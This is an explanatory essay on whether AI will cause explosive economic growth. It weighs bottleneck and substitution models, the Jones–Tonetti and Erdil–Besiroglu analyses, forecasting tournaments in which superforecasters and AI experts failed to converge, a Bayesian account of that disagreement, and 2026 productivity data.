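In a hypothetical economy that produces only houses, each house takes one person a year to design and another person a year to build. With 50 designers and 50 builders, the economy produces 50 houses a year. If AI then designs houses for free and the designers retrain as builders, the economy produces 100 houses a year. Better design software can't raise output any further, because construction has become the bottleneck.

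In reality, a good designer might save some construction work by planning a house that is easier to build. The table shows how output in this economy grows as design gets cheaper, for three values of σ, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other.

| Cost of design | σ = 0 (no substitution) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One tenth | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
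| One hundredth | 2.0 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Free | 2 | 4 | No limit |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between inputs, is below 1, output has a ceiling however cheap one input becomes. If σ is 0.5 and the cost of design falls by 99%, design's share of total spending falls from 50% to 9%, so making design even cheaper would hardly help.

The ceiling can still be very high if AI does most of the work. Suppose AI did 90% of all work for free and everyone it displaced moved into the remaining 10%. Output would rise tenfold if σ were 0 and a hundredfold if σ were 0.5. A tenfold rise would add about 12 percentage points to annual growth if it took 20 years, and about 3 if it took 75. A bottleneck therefore doesn't rule out very fast growth for a few decades. Anyone who expects slow growth from AI that can do most work must also expect it to take over that work slowly or remain expensive.

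### An estimate from past automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use American economic history to judge how slowly automation might raise growth. In their model, σ is below 1, and either people or machines can do each task. A company switches a task to machines when their cost falls to that of people, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do, by at least 5 percentage points a year in the paper's estimates. At 5 points a year, if a task costs $100 either way on the day of the switch, ten years later a machine can do it for about $61, while a person still costs $100.

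The two economists calculated that nearly all the TFP growth in US private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if companies had automated nothing new after 1950, even with continued improvement in the machines they already used. Better machines did little for total output unless companies also kept moving work from people to machines.

Jones and Tonetti then used the model to project growth as machines gradually take over research as well as production. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years and eventually reaches 5% a year or more in all their scenarios. But it accelerates so slowly that output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would be with constant growth, and 19% higher in 2060. That works out to an extra 0.2 percentage points of growth a year up to 2040 and 0.7 percentage points a year over the following two decades.

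Growth in the very long run depends on whether people keep doing any tasks. If machines eventually do everything, income in the model becomes infinite within a finite time. If people keep a small set of tasks forever, workers end up with all the income, and growth falls to the slow rate at which people get better at their jobs. On a third path, capital's share of income settles at a constant level. Output per person is very similar on all three paths for the next 75 years, so an economist who believed this model could forecast ordinary growth for 2050 and still expect explosive growth in the following century.

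Jones and Tonetti warn that their exact numbers are likely to change. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT what fraction of tasks each industry had automated at different times, and they consider this the weakest part of their results so far. It is also unclear which part of history AI will resemble. Another version of their paper adds a calibration based on the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, to represent AI as a break with the past. That calibration suits readers who expect AI to spread through law and medicine as fast as automation spread through the computer industry.

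An economist can expect growth to accelerate slowly without doubting the technology. Charles Jones wrote in the summer of 2026 that AI would probably be the most transformative technology of modern times, yet he expected only a modest effect on growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

### Workers that the economy can build

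The argument for very fast growth starts from the fact that companies can build machines but not people. As a company buys more machines, it eventually runs short of workers to use them, and each new machine adds less than the one before. AI that could do all the work would remove this limit. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which AI automates production, so that capital helps to make more capital, and models in which it automates research, so that capital also helps to improve itself. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how much growth each effect could produce.

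For production alone, they assume that nobody invents anything new and that the economy invests part of its output in ordinary capital and part in AI workers. In this model, growth exceeds 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of an AI system that can replace one worker and s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. Erdil and Besiroglu put c at about $15,000, the price of enough computing hardware to match a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power. At that price, a saving rate of 20% is enough, and Western countries have saved that much in the past.

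Growth in the model is very sensitive to the cost of an AI worker, c. Before subtracting equipment that wears out, growth is proportional to s × c^(−0.7), where s is the savings rate. The table shows how growth varies with c in an economy that saves 20%.

| Cost of an AI worker | Growth if nothing wears out | Growth if 10% of equipment wears out each year |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 30% | 20% |
| $30,000 | 18% | 8% |
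| $60,000 | 11% | 1% |

The $15,000 also covers only computing. An AI system that replaces a bricklayer needs a robot body as well, and its software has to use computing power as efficiently as the brain does. But the calculation assumes that computing never gets cheaper, although its price has fallen for decades.

Research makes the argument stronger. If AI workers count as capital, output is

Y = A × K^β

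where K is capital, A is the level of technology, and β is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Research raises A, but new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Let r be the percentage by which technology eventually rises for each 1% increase in research effort. Growth keeps accelerating if

r + β > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32, based on a study of US productivity. In an economy that needs human workers, β is about 0.3, so β + r is about 0.62 and the feedback dies out. If machines can do everything, β is about 1 and β + r is about 1.32. Doubling capital and research would then multiply output by about 2.5, leaving more than twice as much to invest in the next round. Each doubling of output would raise the growth rate by about a quarter, so growth that started at 10% a year would reach about 30% after five doublings.

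A fast switch to AI could also cause a temporary boom, even without lasting feedback, because many companies would gain at once. But Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation or shortages of land, energy or capital could prevent explosive growth.

### Whether any work stays human

The bottleneck argument is an objection to the assumption that β stays close to 1. Suppose machines do 90% of work by value and people do the rest. At first β is 0.9 and r + β is 1.22, so growth accelerates. But as machine work becomes abundant, it gets cheaper relative to human work. With σ at 0.5 and a fixed amount of human work, the share of income that goes to people rises in proportion to output.

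| Output (start = 1) | Share of income for human work | β | r + β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.8 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.7 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.82 |

If a tenth of all work stayed human forever, the feedback would stop producing explosive growth soon after output had tripled, and output could never exceed ten times its starting level. Jones and Tonetti's path with permanently human tasks works the same way. Yet at 30% a year, output would triple in a little over four years, so the economy could still have a short boom unlike anything in modern history.

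Optimists reply that AI would soon take over the last human tasks too. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that many objections don't account for AI that really can replace people across a wide range of work, and that few critics calculate how much growth a given bottleneck would allow.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a more specific criticism of Jones and Tonetti's model. In the model, a new idea improves machines on every task in a fixed pattern, but in reality companies would concentrate their research on whatever was holding them back. Once house designs were free, for example, a robot that could build houses would be very valuable, so companies would try to develop one. The model also has no digital workers that companies could add to the human workforce, and it doesn't distinguish AI research from other research, so AI can't specifically speed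 up its own improvement. Coey admits that suggesting these changes is much easier than building a model that includes them. Until somebody does, it is hard to know whether they would add half a percentage point or ten percentage points to growth by 2040.

In Epoch AI's model, under its default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI has automated somewhere between 50% and 70% of them. The speed of automation probably explains much of this. By the simple formula from the house example, free automation of 30% of all work would double output if σ were 0.5. Growth would be 20% a year if this took four years, and less than 2% a year if it took forty.

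History gives economists a reason to doubt such models. *On not feeling the AGI* points out that the same simplifications would have led people to expect explosive growth from farm machinery and rapidly improving computer chips. It quotes the economist Dietrich Vollrath, who argues that explosive growth may "eat itself" because people want some of everything, such as both shoes and live concerts. When machines made food cheap, families did not spend all their extra income on food, and farming shrank as a share of the economy. Optimists can answer that a tractor was useless outside farming, whereas general AI could move into whatever people bought next, although it would then have to provide things like concerts that people wanted to attend.

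Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, considers it misleading to cite the Industrial Revolution's roughly fifteenfold rise in growth as support for expecting explosive growth from AI. Growth in British output per person rose from about 0.07% a year before 1652 to about 1% by 1850, but output varied so much from year to year that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution often saw annual growth of ten times the long-run average. That was only 0.7%, which one good harvest could bring, while ten times today's 2% would be 20%. Clancy estimates that an acceleration of similar size relative to the normal variation in growth would raise growth in the richest economies today to about 2.8% a year. This method can show how unusual 20% growth would be, but not whether AI would cause it.

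### Very capable AI and growth of 4% to 5%

In September 2026, Ben Moll and Alex Imas accepted most of what optimists believe about the technology but rejected the optimists' growth forecasts. Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI's capabilities has already begun and will continue. They also show that a slightly extended textbook model can produce double-digit growth with reasonable-looking numbers, because automation removes the shortage of labor. Their baseline forecast is growth of 4% to 5% a year, but it does not extend to 2080 or 2100.

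Moll and Imas suggest thinking about how much richer a country will be before thinking about its growth rate. Doubling output in 15 years would be an enormous change, but it requires average growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make the economy a hundred times larger in 30 years. Moll and Imas believe that most people's forecasts would imply much lower growth rates if they were asked about future income instead. Karger and colleagues asked for growth rates, which may have raised some of the highest forecasts.

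For double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years, Moll and Imas argue, five conditions would all have to hold:

- Companies automate work quickly throughout the economy.
- People keep spending a large share of their income on the things that machines produce.
- Customers can afford the extra output, and companies invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

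The condition about spending is a broad form of the bottleneck argument. It fails if people want a human nurse or teacher, if a job is too messy to automate completely, or if land and raw materials run short. Some evidence also points against quick automation. Fortune reports that the payments company Ramp found 56.1% of businesses were paying for AI in August 2026, only 0.4 percentage points more than in July. But this figure measures whether a company pays for any AI at all, so it would not show even a large increase in use by companies that already pay.

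Most of the growth models omit the conditions about customers and cyberattacks. Korinek and colleagues, for example, leave weak demand out of their scenarios. If many workers lost their wages, they would buy less, and companies might not build the machines that the models assume. The owners of the machines would receive more income, but they might not spend or invest it fast enough to make up for the lost wages.

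The five conditions may not all be necessary. Erdil and Besiroglu's production model generates 30% growth without any new technology if AI workers are cheap enough, so the condition about research isn't essential in every model. The conditions also depend on one another, since AI good enough to automate research would probably also be good enough to automate most other office work. If each condition had an 80% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be 33% if they were independent, but it could be higher because they are linked.

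Moll argues that the forecasts are high because people in AI companies see dramatic changes around them and assume that the whole economy will change in the same way. Moll compares this to Germany's gas crisis of 2022, when industry insiders drew conclusions about the whole economy from their own part of it, according to Fortune. This may well explain some of the forecasts, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, because programming could be an early example of what will happen to other work.

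Some optimists also claim less than their critics suggest. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, has argued that human-level AI would set off an "industrial explosion." Grilo (2026) writes in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's analyses show such an explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Moll and Imas also distinguish what can happen in a growth model from what will probably happen.

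Two well-known optimists, the philosopher Will MacAskill and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, have answered with a bet against Moll. They win if US real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak in a single year by the end of 2033, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). Moll owes $80,000 if that happens and receives $20,000 if it doesn't. The optimists expect to make money if they think the chance is above 20%, and Moll does if he thinks it is below 20%, so both sides can believe that growth will probably stay under 15%.

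The economist Robin Hanson has sided with Moll. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a model Hanson published in 2001, in which growth rises from 4.3% a year to about 40% once machines do most jobs.

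## Whether argument and events have narrowed the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, has tested twice whether people who disagree about AI can persuade one another. The first test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts from June to October 2022.

For a question on transformative growth, forecasters in the tournament estimated the chance that, in some year before 2100, world real GDP would exceed 115% of its highest level in any earlier year. The median superforecaster started at 5% and the median AI expert at 25%, according to the Asterisk magazine essay *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). After months of sharing arguments, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, while the AI experts' median was still 25%.

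The organizers had given people good reasons to listen to each other. Forecasters worked in teams and could win prizes for persuasive written explanations, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). Since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, the organizers also rewarded people for predicting the other group's answers, which gave superforecasters a reason to work out what the experts believed and why.

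The tournament offers only indirect evidence about the two professions, because superforecasters are not economists. But in Karger and colleagues' survey, superforecasters and economists had the same median growth forecast for the late 2040s, and superforecasters relied on past growth more than any other group. The tournament can therefore suggest how people who start from past growth respond to arguments for explosive growth, though it can't show how economists would respond, because economists already know the growth models behind many of those arguments.

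### Five answers behind the 25%

Many of the 80 experts worked on dangers other than AI, such as nuclear war and pandemics, though Asterisk calls them all "AI experts." Few of the AI specialists answered the growth question. Hadshar compares the tournament's results with those of a follow-up survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023 without prizes or discussion. The table gives median answers, with the number of people in brackets. Its first row covers only people who also took the follow-up survey.

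| Chance of growth above 15% in one year | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, by 2100 | 2.75% (34) | 16.9% (10) | 25% (5) |
| Follow-up, by 2100 | 3% (78) | 10% (58) | 5% (23) |
| Follow-up, by 2070, with the label "transformative AI" | 3.8% (78) | 16% (58) | 15% (23) |

The median of five answers is the middle person's answer, so an unchanged median of 25% could mean little more than that one person did not change their answer. Among the 23 AI experts in the follow-up, the median was only 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%. The tenfold gap in the tournament may partly reflect who happened to answer.

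The AI experts also contradicted themselves, giving a 15% chance of such growth by 2070 but 5% by 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The main difference between the questions is that the 2070 question used the term "transformative AI," while the 2100 question mentioned only GDP. Many AI experts evidently had no settled view about growth and gave a higher number when the wording led them to think about AI.

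Participants in the follow-up also estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or an equally profound transformation. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070 and AI experts 20%. If growth above 15% could happen only with AGI, we can estimate how likely each group thought such growth would be once AGI existed by dividing its probability of that growth by its probability of AGI. This gives 3.8/13, or about 29%, for superforecasters and 15/20, or 75%, for AI experts.

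On these rough figures, superforecasters and AI experts disagreed more about what AGI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive. If superforecasters had adopted the AI experts' estimate of the chance of AGI, their chance of explosive growth by 2070 would have risen from 3.8% to 5.8%. If they had instead adopted the AI experts' view of AGI's effects, it would have risen to almost 10%. Three years later, Karger and colleagues found the same pattern among economists, though for much smaller differences in growth.

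### Two months of argument

The tournament covered dozens of subjects, so participants may not have spent long enough on any one of them. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a more intensive "adversarial collaboration" in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the 22 participants as generalist forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the risk AI poses to humanity in the next century.

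Each participant spent 20 to 80 hours on the project, according to Asterisk. They had to summarize the other side's main arguments well enough to satisfy the people who held them. The two sides still did not converge.

This experiment was about danger to humanity rather than growth, and a person can expect explosive growth without a catastrophe, or the reverse. It does show that disagreements about AI can last even when both sides understand each other's arguments, so misunderstanding is probably not the main reason they last. But the organizers chose people who already disagreed, and people with less firm views might have been easier to persuade.

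Some of the disagreement about AI risk turned out to be about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some skeptics saw a real chance of a catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Disagreement about growth may also be partly about timing. Ben Moll and Alex Imas, for instance, reject double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years but make no claim about 2080.

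### Weak arguments and strong starting beliefs

Asterisk argues that the stalemate persists because the arguments are weak evidence. People start with different beliefs, formed from "a lifetime of evidence" that mostly has nothing to do with AI, and weak evidence should not change those beliefs much. The essay's first example is Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth rises above 20% under some assumptions and continues as usual under others. A reader who finds the second set more plausible can finish the paper with the same view as before.

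Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence, makes this explanation more precise. It uses odds, the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 25% is odds of 1 to 3. Then

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

where the strength is how many times more likely we would be to see the evidence if explosive growth were coming than if it weren't. The table applies this to the two starting points in the tournament.

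| Strength of the evidence | Person who starts at 5% | Person who starts at 25% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 5% | 25% | 20 points |
| 2 | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| 10 | 34% | 77% | 42 points |
| 100 | 84% | 97% | 13 points |

Both people respond reasonably, yet moderately strong evidence pushes them further apart in percentage points, and only overwhelming evidence brings them close together. A failure to converge is therefore not a sign that either side is stubborn.

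But different starting beliefs can't fully explain what happened in the tournament. When the superforecasters went from 5% to 2.5%, their odds halved, as if they had seen evidence with a strength of about 0.5. The same evidence should have taken the AI experts from 25% to about 14%. Since their median did not change, the two groups must have judged the arguments differently, or the superforecasters were partly moving toward one another. On the question of when advanced AI would arrive, Hadshar reports that the spread of the superforecasters' answers shrank by 38% during the tournament, while that of the AI experts grew by 35%. (With so few AI experts, chance is a third possibility.)

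Some of these starting beliefs are about economics. In a 2023 debate in the same magazine, Tamay Besiroglu thought growth of 20% a year or more was likely if AI could do every kind of human mental work. His opponent, Clancy, thought it unlikely even with AI that capable, and explains the skeptic's side in *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* Asterisk reports that people are still making the same arguments about bottlenecks and slow adoption.

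The gap of at most half a percentage point between the professions in Karger and colleagues' survey need not contradict Asterisk's explanation, because the survey asked for growth in a particular period, while the tournament asked for the chance of one extraordinary year at any time this century. If an AI expert gives explosive growth a 25% chance by 2100, spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, the chance of it happening before 2050 is only about 9%. That is too low to affect a median forecast for the late 2040s and barely enough to affect a 90th percentile.

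The two results can therefore both be right. In forecasting the next few years, both professions can start from the same recent growth figures. They have nothing comparable for the second half of the century, so those forecasts depend more on their general beliefs about technology and history.

The survey fits less well with the Asterisk essay's division into two camps. The essay relies on Cunningham's list of public forecasts, but the two professions' forecasts overlap much more in Karger and colleagues' survey. Different starting beliefs may well explain why two particular people can't agree, but a person's profession is a poor guide to their starting beliefs.

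### AI progress compared with forecasts

Events may be more persuasive than arguments, and AI has improved much faster than most people expected. Todd compared forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. What they said would happen in six months typically took six to 18 months.

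| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
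| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were already higher than most people's. The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, on the equations of fluid flow.

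Todd chose which forecasts to include, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also reports that participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters did so most. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well across all 38 questions that came due by mid-2025, so the superforecasters' weakness was specific to AI.

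Forecasters did better in a survey about 2025 that Epoch AI scored. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also fairly close on computer use and software engineering, but were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test.

None of these comparisons gives a separate score for economists. Despite the surprise, LEAP's experts raised their rating of AI's importance by 2040 only slightly during nine months of this progress.

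Todd also checked a prediction about the economy. Most forecasters, including Todd, had correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

### Growth and productivity in 2026

US growth is still ordinary. The Philadelphia Fed's professional forecasters expected growth of a little over 2% for 2026. AI's clearest effect on growth so far comes from spending on data centers, which raises demand whether or not AI makes anyone more productive.

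Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy to estimate how much the data center construction boom has raised GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About three-quarters of the extra spending went to imports, mainly computers, which add to other countries' GDP. In the model, the Fed also raises interest rates in response, which holds back other investment, such as housing. As a result, the boom raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

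The construction boom, which began in mid-2024, raised the level of GDP 0.3% above what it would otherwise have been. Spread over a little more than two years, that adds about 0.13 percentage points a year to growth. The accompanying rise in share prices made people richer and more willing to spend, which brought the total effect on the level of GDP to about 0.6%. According to the model, if the construction boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would fall by about half a point in the following year.

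Furman's calculation leaves out productivity gains from AI, which are closer to what the long-term forecasts are about. Furman believes these gains have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large." In July 2026, Furman told Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, that AI might have added a total of about 0.5 percentage points to productivity since 2019. Over the same period, output per hour grew by 2.1% a year, or about 14% in all.

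*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts labor productivity growth at 2.4% a year since 2022, compared with 1.3% from 2013 to 2019. But output grew at about its earlier pace, while hours worked grew much more slowly. In the internet boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual rate of about 3% a year to about 5%.

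CSIS compared industries to test whether AI explains the change. None of six measures of exposure to AI predicted where productivity accelerated through 2024 or where companies cut hours. The industries that had kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 cut back most. This suggests that companies were mainly correcting earlier overstaffing, but the detailed data end in 2024, before AI agents could do much of the work they do now.

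Output per hour can also rise because people work harder or use their machines more. CSIS reports that the San Francisco Fed's measure of total factor productivity (TFP), which adjusts for this, grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Yicai that labor productivity growth slowed in 2026 and that TFP was falling by his calculation.

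Weak results so far don't rule out large gains later. Furman told Yicai that perhaps a tenth of companies had worked out how to use AI and become much more productive. He said most had not used it seriously, and some were less productive for now because they were paying people to experiment with it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small and that the recent pickup mostly has other causes. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects.

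### Why faster AI progress does not settle the growth question

Ordinary growth in 2026 is almost useless for choosing between the long-term forecasts, because nearly everyone predicted it. Suppose that people who expect explosive growth in the 2030s would have given it a 90% chance, and people who expect none would have given it 95%. By Bayes' rule, someone who thought explosive growth was 25% likely should now think it is 24% likely.

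AI's success on tests is much stronger evidence, but mainly about AI's capabilities. If recent events convinced everyone that Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario was coming, and each group kept its median growth forecast for that scenario in the late 2040s (3.5% for economists and 5.3% for AI experts), the gap between them would grow from 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points. Economists would have learned that they were too cautious about AI progress, but they would have no reason to adopt the AI experts' view of its effect on growth.

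Moll and Imas already accept rapid AI progress but not the growth forecasts that usually go with it. They were responding partly to Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher who advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas took this to mean growth of 100% a year.

Revenue is more closely related to GDP than a test score is, but it can also mislead. Based on Furman's figures, US GDP is about $34 trillion a year, so $100 billion of revenue equals about 0.3% of it. Much of that revenue also does not add to GDP. If a law firm pays $1 million for an AI subscription and does the same work for the same fees, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises by up to $1 million and the law firm's falls by $1 million. GDP rises only if the firm produces more, or if the people and money it frees up produce something elsewhere. But a customer may gain far more from AI than it pays,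 so low revenue would not prove that AI's effect was small.

How soon growth data could settle the argument depends on how far apart the forecasts are. Suppose that growth typically differs from its trend by 1.5 percentage points in any one year, and that the years are independent. To tell two trends apart with reasonable confidence takes roughly

years of data = (2 × 1.5 / difference between the trends)²

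Trend growth of 10% would be distinguishable from 2.5% within a year or so, while Moll and Imas's 4% to 5% would take roughly one and a half to four years. Distinguishing the AI experts' 3.0% from the economists' 2.5% would take 36 years.
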